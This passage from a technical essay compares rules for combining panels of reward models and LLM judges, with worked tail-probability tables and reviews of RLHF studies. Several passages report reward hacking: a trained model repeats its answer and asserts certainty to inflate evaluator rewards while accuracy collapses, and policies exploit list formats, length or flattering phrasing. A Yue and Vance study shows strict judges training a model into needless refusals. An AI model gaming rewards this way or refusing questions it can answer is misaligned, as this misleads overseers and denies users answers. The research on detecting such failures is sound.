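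The minimum also has drawbacks when errors are normal. On average, it lies below the true value by 0.56 standard deviations with two proxies, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. This shift matters only if the spread of errors differs between candidates. With five proxies, the minimum is only about as precise as an average of 2.2 proxies.

### The trade-off between the two tails

The minimum is the last of the rules that take the k-th largest of n scores, with k running from 1 to n. The k-th largest score has an upper tail index of kα and a lower tail index of (n − k + 1)α. These always add up to (n + 1)α, which is 9 for five proxies with a tail index of 1.5.

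| Score reported | Upper index | Lower index | More than 10 points too high | More than 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Second-highest | 3 | 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Median | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Second-lowest | 6 | 3 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Minimum | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

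The second-lowest score suits a developer who worries more about overrating candidates than underrating them. Its variance is finite, and it is 50 times less likely than the minimum to be far too low. It still overrates a candidate by more than 10 points only once in 20 million cases. With normal errors, its downward shift is 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for the minimum.

If the two tails differ, each index in the table uses the α of its own tail. The minimum is a reasonable choice when the lower tail is light, as it was in the original running example. When the lower tail has an index of 0.8, even the second-lowest score has infinite variance, because its index is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is below 2. The developer then has to use the median.

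### Dropping only the highest scores

Another cautious method is to drop the g highest scores and average the rest. This raises the upper tail index to (g + 1)α but leaves the lower index at α. The next table gives the results for five proxies whose errors have heavy upper and lower tails, ignoring errors below 10 points.

| Highest scores dropped | More than 10 points too high | More than 10 points too low |
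|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 1 in 224 | 0.45% |
| 1 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.64% |
| 2 | 1 in 12 million | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.8% |
| 4 (minimum) | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

Dropping just one score greatly reduces overratings and adds few underratings. The last step, from averaging two scores to using only one, makes already negligible overratings about ten times rarer but nearly triples the underratings. The second-lowest score has finite variance, unlike any of these averages.

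Reinforcement learning researchers used one-sided trimming before the problem became familiar in language models. In simulated robot control, a critic predicts the total future reward of each action. The robot's controller favors actions with high predictions, and later predictions build on those values, so overestimates spread. The standard remedy in 2020 was to train two critics and take the lower prediction. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, objected that this is coarse, because the correction can be adjusted only by adding or removing a whole critic, and wasteful, because it discards every prediction but one.

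Their method, truncated quantile critics, works in three steps:

1. Each of five critics predicts 25 values that describe the range of possible total rewards.
2. The algorithm pools the 125 values and drops the highest, typically about 8%, or 10 values.
3. It averages the remaining 115.

In a toy problem with known true values, trimming gave lower bias and variance than averaging the critics or taking their minimum. On a simulated walking robot, the trimming method's average return was 7,030, compared with 5,760 for soft actor-critic, which uses the minimum of two critics. Trimming does not account for the whole gain, because the method also had more critics and Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the number of dropped values separately for each robot. A follow-up, *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), stresses that results are sensitive to how many values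 are dropped and that the best number differs between environments.

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that pooling the values first would help if one critic were badly wrong, because the largest outliers would all come from it. The typical setting drops 10 values, which would help only partly. If all 25 of one critic's values were far too high, 15 of them would remain in the average of 115. Only the largest setting they tried, which drops 25 values, would remove that critic completely.

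### When low outliers do harm

In best-of-N, a candidate that the minimum badly underrates is effectively removed from the selection. If underratings are unrelated to quality, losing 4.9% of 1,000 candidates is like drawing 951, which hardly matters. The loss is larger when good candidates are scarce. If only one of 20 answers is correct, the minimum underrates it by more than 10 points 4.9% of the time. If five are correct, the minimum underrates all five by that much on fewer than one in a million questions.

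Training on expected reward is more sensitive, because the size of each score counts. Among 256 answers scored by the minimum, there is a 33% chance that at least one is scored more than 100 points too low, and that answer can dominate the update. Underratings lower the mean score by about 1.5 points. A model could recover those points by never producing the underrated answers, which would require a KL divergence of only 0.05, a penalty of 0.5 points at β = 10. This gain is limited, unlike the gain from overrating, because the model can at most avoid all of the errors. But training would still reward the model for avoiding answers that may be perfectly good.

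The minimum has this problem even when the score scale is bounded. Suppose five judges each fail independently 10% of the time, and the pipeline wrongly records every failure as zero, the bottom of the scale. The minimum is then zero for 41% of answers, the second-lowest score for 8.1% and the median for 0.9%. If the judges score an answer at 7 points whenever they don't fail, its minimum averages 4.1 with a standard deviation of 3.4. The expected difference between the minimum scores of answers worth 7 and 8 shrinks from 1 point to 0.59, so a training algorithm needs many more samples to detect it.

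The minimum does the most damage when it underrates good answers. Judges may disagree more about an unusual answer than about a conventional one, and greater disagreement lowers the expected minimum even when errors are normal with mean zero. Suppose an unusual answer is worth 8 and its scores have a standard deviation of 2, while a conventional answer is worth 7 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With five judges, the expected minimum is 5.7 for the better answer and 6.4 for the worse one. With ten judges, the gap widens to 4.9 against 6.2.

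### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Instead of taking the lowest score, a developer can average the scores and subtract a penalty that grows with their spread. The version that Coste and colleagues tested is

mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is taken across the proxies' scores for one answer. In best-of-N, λ = 0.5 worked best for them.

Under this rule, a large overrating by one proxy lowers the answer's combined score. If one of five proxies is wrong by e points and the others are exactly right, the mean changes by e/5 and the variance is 4e²/25. With λ = 0.5, the combined score changes by e/5 − 2e²/25. An overrating of 1.25 points raises the score by 0.125, which is the largest increase a single error can produce. An overrating of 100 points lowers it by 780.

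Squaring the errors halves the lower tail index, to α/2. At α = 1.5 the index is 0.75, so the expected combined score is minus infinity. Even if no proxy ever scores a candidate too low, the combined score is more than 10 points too low for about 3.5% of candidates in the running example. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100. A value of λ that worked for one set of reward models may therefore not suit another.

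Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean gives a penalty that grows in proportion to a large error instead of its square. If one of n proxies has an error e and the rest have none, the standard deviation is e·√(n − 1)/n, so a multiplier of 1/√(n − 1) cancels a single overrating. For five proxies the multiplier is 0.5. The combined score's error then has an upper tail index of 2α and a lower tail index of α, the same as when the developer drops the highest score and averages the rest.

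Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain and show that a cautious developer who trains with a KL penalty of weight β should use

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

with the average taken over the possible values of r. For a panel, this means averaging over the proxies' scores. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the minimum. Expanding it for large β gives the mean minus variance/(2β), plus further terms, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1.

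The omitted terms matter a lot when one score is extreme. The table compares the rules on four ordinary scores (6, 7, 7 and 8) and a faulty fifth.

| Rule | Fifth score is 60 | Fifth score is −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6 | −2.4 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Second-lowest | 7 | 6 |
| Highest dropped, rest averaged | 7 | −5 |
| Minimum | 6 | −40 |
| Mean − 0.5 · variance | −207 | −179 |
| Mean − 0.5 · standard deviation | 7.0 | −11.8 |
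| Full formula, β = 1 | 7.0 | −38.4 |

The full formula limits the effect of the overrating well. One of five scores, however large, can raise the result at most β·log(5/4), or 0.22 points here, above what the other four give. But the result is never more than β·log n above the minimum, so an underrating lowers it almost as much as it lowers the minimum. A heavy lower tail therefore defeats the full formula too. If the possible values of r have such a tail, the average of e^(−r/β) is infinite at every β, and the formula gives minus infinity for every answer.

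### The first comparison on language models

Researchers have compared these rules in several training experiments with particular reward models. None of the experiments described here measured the tails of the proxies' errors, so they don't show whether heavy tails explain the differences in performance.

Coste and colleagues ran the first such comparison in 2023. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. Each panel had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The language model they optimized had 1.4 billion parameters.

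In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final result over a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually lost some of its gains, while the other two rules did not. Yet the final differences between the rules were tiny. With proxies of 44 million parameters, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single proxies 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

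The choice of rule mattered more in training with PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies (7 million parameters), the corresponding win rates were 50.8% for the mean, 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. Without a KL penalty, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty fully prevented the decline, but adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, did. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final model. One likely reason the rule mattered more in PPO is that training moves the model further from its starting point. Best-of-12,500 has a KL divergence of 8.4, while some training runs passed 150, although Coste and colleagues calculated the two figures differently.

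The closest they came to measuring errors was tracking how much the five proxies disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between proxies rose about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This fits their explanation that a model trained on the mean exploits whichever proxy overrates it, but it does not show whether a few enormous errors or many moderate ones were responsible. Four proxies performed noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

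### Later comparisons disagree

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) repeated the comparison with five larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs that a reward model or panel ranks correctly on RewardBench, a standard test.

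| Reward | Accuracy | Best win rate | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean − 0.5 · variance | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

The three panels delayed the decline by the same amount and barely changed the peak. The minimum had the lowest accuracy in the table, but training with it produced a better model than training with the mean, which had the highest accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy therefore poorly predicted which rule would remain reliable during training.

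Sun and colleagues' method, PURM, uses one reward model that outputs a normal distribution for each answer. It subtracts a penalty based on how much that distribution overlaps with those of other answers. The overlap is between 0 and 1, so with their weight of 10 the penalty cannot exceed 10 points, whereas a variance penalty has no limit. At a weight of 50, the model failed to learn a stable strategy.

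Two other experiments tested a new method against all three rules, so the rules can be compared with each other indirectly. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 compare answers. The table shows their method's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, so a smaller number means the opposing rule did better.

| Task | Against the mean | Against the minimum | Against the variance penalty |
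|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 55 | 33 | 49 |
| Harmless dialogue | 55 | 50 | 52 |
| General instructions | 41 | 22 | 28 |
| Summarization | 32 | 38 | 16 |

The minimum was the strongest competing method on the first three tasks and the weakest on summarization. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, got the opposite of the dialogue results with panels of four reward models based on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Their best method beat the mean by 4.4 points, the variance penalty by 10.2 and the minimum by 16.8. They tested on general instructions, as Miao and colleagues did in the third row of the table, so the task alone cannot explain the disagreement.

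Differences between panels in the balance of overrating and underrating would explain these reversals, but different models, judges and training settings could also produce them. Afrin and Shihab similarly conclude from earlier work on ensembles that no rule is correct in general, because each is exposed to different combinations of the proxies' errors.

The minimum offers even less protection when the proxies measure different things. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports training with separate rewards for correct answers and for brief ones. Every standard way of combining the two rewards either failed to learn, collapsed or degraded badly. The minimum was among those that fell to about 0.4 times the reference level, while the paper's own method stayed near 0.9.

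### Pessimistic best-of-N with one reward model

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism without a panel. They train a small network to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar answers, so they use its squared prediction error to measure novelty. They select answers by the reward minus a multiple of this error.

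They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus novelty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
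| Lowest novelty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, leaving out the reward worked best, which suggests that the reward model was misleading there. Yu and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, the expected shortfall relative to the best candidate stops growing with N. They assume normally distributed answer features and linear rewards, so the proof does not cover heavy-tailed errors.

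In their examples, the reward model made both kinds of error. It ranked a long, wrong solution to one problem first among 1,000 answers, and a short, correct solution to another problem 976th. The novelty penalty moved the correct solution to first place. Taking the minimum over a panel that included this reward model would have kept that solution near the bottom, however high its other scores were.

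The novelty penalty helped because the correct solution looked familiar. It followed the task's required answer format, and the wrong solution did not. On a task where the best answers are unusual, the same penalty would lower their scores.

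## When all proxies make the same extreme error

The median, the trimmed mean and the minimum have lighter upper tails than a single proxy because independent proxies rarely make large errors on the same candidate. A common cause of error removes that protection. To see why, split each proxy's error into a part S that is the same for every proxy and a private part Pᵢ:

score of proxy i = V + S + Pᵢ.

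Now add a constant c to every score. The sum of n scores rises by nc, so the mean rises by c. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the median, the trimmed mean and the minimum use the same proxies as before and also rise by c. In median-of-means, every group average rises by c, and so does the median of those averages. Setting c equal to S gives, for each of these rules,

combined score = V + S + (the rule applied to P₁, …, Pₙ).

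The choice of combining rule therefore affects only the private errors. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help either, because adding the shared error S to every score leaves their spread unchanged. Capping each score limits S but does not remove it.

If every proxy overrates a candidate by more than 10 points, any combined score between the lowest and highest proxy scores also overrates it by more than 10 points, even if the proxies' errors differ in size.

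### Sharing 5% of the extreme errors

In the running example, each of five proxies overrates a candidate by more than 10 points 1% of the time. Suppose 5% of those overratings come from a common cause that gives all five proxies the same error. The cause then affects 0.05% of candidates, or 1 in 2,000, and every rule overrates those candidates by more than 10 points. The table assumes that shared errors follow the same power law as private ones.

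| Rule | Above 10 points, independent | Above 10 points, 5% shared | Above 100 points, independent | Above 100 points, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 224 | 1 in 211 | 1 in 7,071 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 63,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3.2 billion | 1 in 63,000 |
| Minimum | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3·10^17 | 1 in 63,000 |

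The median now overrates candidates by more than 10 points about 50 times as often as before, and the minimum does so five million times as often. The mean hardly changes, because private errors still cause most of its failures. The median still fails about one-ninth as often as the mean at 10 points, but the minimum is no longer noticeably better than the median. All four rules have the same tail index again, 1.5, because the shared errors dominate far out in the tail.

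The figures for 100 points depend on all five proxies making errors of the same size on the same candidates. If the common cause made them fail on the same candidates but by independent amounts, the median would exceed 100 points about once in 7 million candidates. The figure for 10 points would still be 1 in 2,000.

Selection makes shared errors matter more. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 39% chance that a shared error overrates at least one by more than 10 points. With independent errors, the median had only a 1% chance of overrating any of them by that much. Among a million candidates, the median's largest error is typically around 630 points with shared errors, compared with 17 with independent ones. Adding more proxies doesn't make shared errors rarer or smaller if the same cause affects the new proxies.

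### Low correlation and joint failure

Ordinary correlation averages over all candidates, so a rare shared fault barely affects it. Suppose two proxies have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, except that a fault adds 20 points to both scores on 1 candidate in 1,000. The fault adds 0.001 × 20², or 0.4, to the covariance. Each proxy's variance is 9 + 0.4, so the correlation is 0.4/9.4, or about 0.04. Yet when one proxy scores a candidate more than 15 points too high, there is about a 95% chance that the other does too.

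That figure is only about 0.3% for a pair with normal errors, the same ordinary spread and a correlation of 0.5. A developer who chose the pair with the lower correlation would therefore get the pair whose proxies make extreme errors together more often.

In the running example, the errors have infinite variance, so the correlation between them does not exist. The events that each proxy is more than 10 points too high do have a correlation, which is about 0.05 with 5% sharing. A joint normal model fitted to that correlation would put the chance that all five proxies are that far off together at about 1 in 190,000, when the true figure is 1 in 2,000. Tail dependence is also only about 5%, but it greatly raises the chance of a joint failure because five independent failures would almost never coincide.

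Knowing exactly how each pair of proxies behaves does not determine how often all the proxies in a larger panel fail together. Suppose three proxies each fail on 1% of candidates, and each pair fails together on 0.01%, as independence predicts. If all three are independent, they fail together on 1 candidate in a million. If instead the third fails whenever two fail, all three fail together on 1 candidate in 10,000, although every pair still looks independent. The minimum of the three then fails 100 times as often as under independence, while the median, which needs two failures, fails about a third as often.

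Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this known fact of probability to groups of language models that answer the same question. If a system always returns one member's answer, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. For three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine β. Chen also models questions that are hard for everyone. With probability π all m models fail, and otherwise each fails independently with probability a, so

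β = π + (1 − π)·a^m.

β never falls below π, however many models a developer adds. A normal distribution fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicts that β will shrink to zero as the group grows, so the error in that prediction increases with the size of the group.

Chen's first measurements seemed to show such a floor. In June 2026, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, more than twice as many as a normal model predicted. Chen withdrew that result in September on the project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), after an audit traced 16 of the failures to faulty grading and one to a truncated answer. Some reference answers had a form, such as "x=5", that no response could match. Faulty grading can therefore look like a weakness that all models share. The corrected count is 0 of 330. Across the benchmarks in the audit, only one question remained that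 every model failed, and raters considered it ambiguous. The theorem is unaffected, but little of the measured evidence for a floor remains.

Language models used as judges do fail together more often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the panel was worth

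9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges, and no number of such judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use the correct labels.

However, a joint normal model with the same correlation and error rate as in Kohli's result also predicts that all nine judges fail on about 5% of items, so the result is not evidence of extra dependence in the tail. Ordinary correlation can therefore be a fair guide to joint failures when errors are frequent and strongly correlated. It is least informative about rare faults, which matter most for selection.

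### What the scores alone cannot show

A developer might hope to recognize a shared error from the scores themselves, perhaps by distrusting answers on which the proxies disagree. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. With n judges, independent shared and private errors, and no fixed differences in severity,

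variance of the mean's error = Var(S) + Var(P)/n,

expected disagreement = ((n − 1)/n)·Var(P).

Disagreement among judges does not measure the error they share, so a panel whose judges agree more can be less accurate. If a panel of five judges has a shared error variance of 9 and a private variance of 1, its disagreement averages only 0.8, but its mean error has a variance of 9.2. If another panel of five has no shared error and a private variance of 9, its disagreement averages 7.2, but its mean error has a variance of only 1.8.

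No calculation on the scores alone can correct an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer 57 points, the answer may be worth 57, or it may be worth 7 and every judge may have overrated it by 50. Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example. Adding any function h of the answer to the true value and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two cases. The proof needs no assumption about tails, and it also applies to weights or detectors learned from unlabeled scores.

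The developer therefore needs a quality signal from outside the panel, but mistakes in that signal look like errors that every proxy shares, which is how the grading faults misled Chen. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the outside signal adds its full variance to the apparent shared error without changing how much the proxies disagree.

A developer can use two outside signals to separate the panel's error from the signals' own errors. Suppose the panel's combined error has a variance of 4, each signal's error has a variance of 5, and all these errors are independent. The difference between the panel's score and one signal then has a variance of 9, which overstates the variance of the panel's error. With two signals, the developer can calculate the panel's difference from each signal for every candidate, subtract the average difference for that signal, multiply the two results,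 and average the products over many candidates. The signals' errors average out, and the result is about 4.

Afrin and Shihab recommend signals that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models may share errors. Even models from different families may not give a usable pair. In their tests, the rankings from two such models correlated at 0.42 on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

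Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, proposes using cases with known answers to measure how much of their lasting error judges share. Scoring the same case repeatedly separates a judge's random noise from its lasting error, and the known answer separates that error from the quality of the case. Comparing the lasting errors case by case then shows how far they overlap.

Methods based on variances are unsuitable for very heavy tails. Under Afrin and Shihab's main guarantee, the best-of-K winner's expected overrating, apart from an offset common to all candidates, is at most √(2v·log K), where v is a constant that exists only if the error's tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's. In the running example there is no such v, and the average product in the two-signal method does not converge as the sample grows. Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee for scores with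 a fixed range, which does not require light tails. But it was uninformative with 80 pairs of math answers, and they estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000 pairs.

With heavy tails, counting extreme errors is better. Suppose each outside signal underrates 1% of candidates by more than 10 points. With one signal, these false alarms would outnumber the genuine shared errors, which affect 1 in 2,000 candidates in the running example, by 20 to 1. If the developer counts only candidates that two independent signals both rate more than 10 points below the panel, false alarms fall to about 1 in 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of the shared-error rate.

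### Training on a shared error

Adding similar proxies makes a training result more predictable but doesn't correct errors the proxies share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies drawn independently from one distribution, such as repeated training runs of the same reward model. The developer trains a language model on their mean score with a KL penalty. As the number of proxies n grows, the true value of the resulting model approaches that of a model trained on the distribution's average score, at a rate of 1/√n. The result is ideal if the average score is correct, but if that score overrates long answers, the developer gets a model trained to write long answers.

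The theorem assumes that scores lie between −B and B. Its constant can be as large as e^(2B/β)/β, which is about 485 million for B = 10 and β = 1. The theorem is useful for identifying where the process ends, but not for choosing the number of proxies.

Arbuzov calculates the corresponding limit for selection with normal errors. A panel of judges scores 20 equally good models, and the model with the top score wins. On his log-odds scale of quality, one judge overrates the winner by 2.09 on average. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their lasting biases are independent, but only to 1.07 if the biases have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, no number of judges can reduce it below 0.89. This limit depends on the size of the biases as well as their correlation, so replacing similar judges with less similar but much more biased ones can raise it.

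Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated early on, in *Helping or Herding?*, that reward models can share failures. They used panels of five reward models. In some panels, each member had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In others, the members shared pretraining and differed only in the random seed of the final stage. For summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-N, the win rate against the starting model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences decided the winners, so it may have shared some of the panels' errors.

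Reinforcement learning exposed errors that even separate pretraining did not remove:

- Answers to requests for help increasingly took the form of lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly half after training.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original text doubled too.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

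The reward models in each panel favored the same habits, so averaging their scores could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In best-of-N, they found only small differences between the mean, the median and more cautious rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

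Afrin and Shihab found much the same in a small test with five judges and up to 32 candidate answers to math problems. Selecting by the panel's mean score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single judge did on average, but none of the five other rules they tried, including the minimum, clearly differed from the mean. The answers came from a weak model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

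Different models on a panel can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the math benchmark GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer and add assertions that no other conclusion was possible.

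Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three frozen models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Each evaluator's reward was the logarithm of a probability, which cannot exceed zero, so the average had no heavy upper tail. The logarithm can fall without limit, so one evaluator that confidently rejected a solution could have lowered the average a great deal. Accuracy collapsed because most evaluators accepted the same empty arguments.

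Proxies can also underrate the same answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. A judge decided which answers were correct. Judges at their usual thresholds accepted too many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

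Before training, a Llama model correctly answered some questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with one strict judge, it refused 98% of those questions. The training data contained only 12 correct answers to questions of this kind, and the judge had rejected 11 of them. When Yue and Vance prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

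Judges from four laboratories had the same weakness. When one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, which is the median of their verdicts, still removed 85% and 95% of the category in the two trained models. Requiring all five judges to accept an answer, as the minimum does, would reject more correct answers at the same thresholds. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because a control group trained with random rejections refused as many questions, spread over other topics.

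### What still helps

A proxy of a different kind can catch errors that the panel shares, provided the aggregator does not let the panel's scores outweigh it. Suppose five judges score an answer 56, 57, 57, 58 and 58, while a program that tests the answer gives it 7. The median of all six scores is 57 and the mean is 48.8. Taking the lower of the panel's median and the program's score instead gives 7. In the running example, a checker that caught 90% of the shared overratings would reduce them from 1 in 2,000 candidates to 1 in 20,000.

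A checker also needs testing, because its verdicts aren't combined with other scores that could offset its mistakes. On one set of questions in Yue and Vance's study, a string-matching answer key rejected 37–39% of the correct answers. A Llama model trained with that key refused 70% of new questions and performed slightly worse than before training.

The alternative signal does not need information that the judges lack. Yue and Vance also rewarded each model for giving the most common answer among 32 samples from its untrained version, or for saying "I don't know" if fewer than 20 samples agreed. On average, this worked as well as using the answer key, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals that they could answer. It did worse in one of six settings, where the untrained model was often confidently wrong, so the threshold needs checking against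 some labeled answers.

Another remedy is to get outside labels for the highest-scoring candidates, which works best together with a robust aggregator. Suppose a developer ranks 1,000 candidates by the median of five proxies, and an expert scores the top five. In the running example with 5% sharing, the pool contains on average about 0.5 candidates that the median overrates by more than 10 points. Only about 1 pool in 5,000 contains at least five, enough to fill the top five places. The mean overrates about 4.7 candidates by that much on average, and the chance of at least five is about one half. The median removes most private errors, so the expert's time goes to the shared ones. These figures assume that shared errors occur independently across candidates. If the model puts the same flattering phrase in many answers, all five top candidates may contain it.

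Labels can help during training even if they cover few examples. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for 10% of the training questions, and accuracy remained stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. The model was its own evaluator in these tests, and the problems had definite answers, so more labels may be needed when quality is a matter of degree.

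Without a checker or labels, the developer can select less strongly by choosing from fewer candidates. The chance that a pool contains a shared overrating of more than 10 points is 39% with 1,000 candidates, 5% with 100 and 1% with 20. In training, the developer can similarly use a larger KL penalty, which shrinks the factor e^(error/β) that an error contributes to an answer's frequency. For a shared error of 5 points, this factor is 148 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 5. The larger penalty also holds back answers that deserve their high scores, so the developer gives up some real improvement.

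## Testing an aggregator before relying on it

Acharya and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of aggregators on language-model judges. They replaced some of the judges' scores with faulty ones and measured how far each aggregator's result was from a reference label. They call their preferred aggregator RoPoLL, short for "robust panel of LLM judges".

### Injecting faults into panels of three

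They collected scores from 13 openly available models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and formed four panels of three judges. The scores covered three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity
- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes
- HelpSteer 3, with 100 pairs of answers and a single score from −4 to 4 for which answer is better.

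For each judge and answer, the researchers replaced the scores with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0% to 50%. They tested four kinds of fault:

- zeros on every attribute, which a parser returns for unreadable output
- mirror-image scores, so that an answer worth 1 out of 4 receives a 3
- random extremes, with each attribute independently at the top or bottom of the scale
- Cauchy errors, which add 10 points and then Cauchy noise with a scale of twice the score range.

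They compared the average, the median of each attribute taken separately, and the geometric median. They measured each method's root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the combined score and the reference label.

### The geometric median

The geometric median extends the ordinary median to judges that return several scores. Each judge's scores define a point, with one coordinate per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points.

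Suppose two sound judges rate an answer (2, 3) and (3, 2) on two attributes, and a faulty third judge rates it (4, 4). The average and the attribute-by-attribute median are both (3, 3). The geometric median is (2.79, 2.79), which is closer to the sound judges' ratings. If the faulty judge gave (400, 400) instead, the average would rise to (135, 135), but the geometric median would stay the same, because a rating's influence on it depends on the rating's direction from the median, not its distance.

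No simple formula gives the geometric median for several attributes, so RoPoLL uses the Weiszfeld iteration:

1. Start at the average of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by the distance from its point to the current estimate.
3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops moving.

In the example, both coordinates start at 3 and fall to 2.89, 2.83 and 2.81 as they approach 2.79. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the estimate lands on a judge's point. The calculation takes microseconds.

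The attributes must share a scale, or the one with the widest range will dominate the distances. HelpSteer 3 has only one score per judge, so it can't be used to compare the geometric median with the ordinary median.

### What the robust rule gained and cost

The average and the geometric median differed most under Cauchy errors on HelpSteer 2. At a fault rate of 40%, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. With random extremes at a rate of 30%, a panel of smaller judges had an error of 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median. The attribute-by-attribute median did about as well as the geometric median against Cauchy errors, but worse against random extremes. With zeros or mirror-image scores, the average and the geometric median stayed within about 0.3 points of each other.

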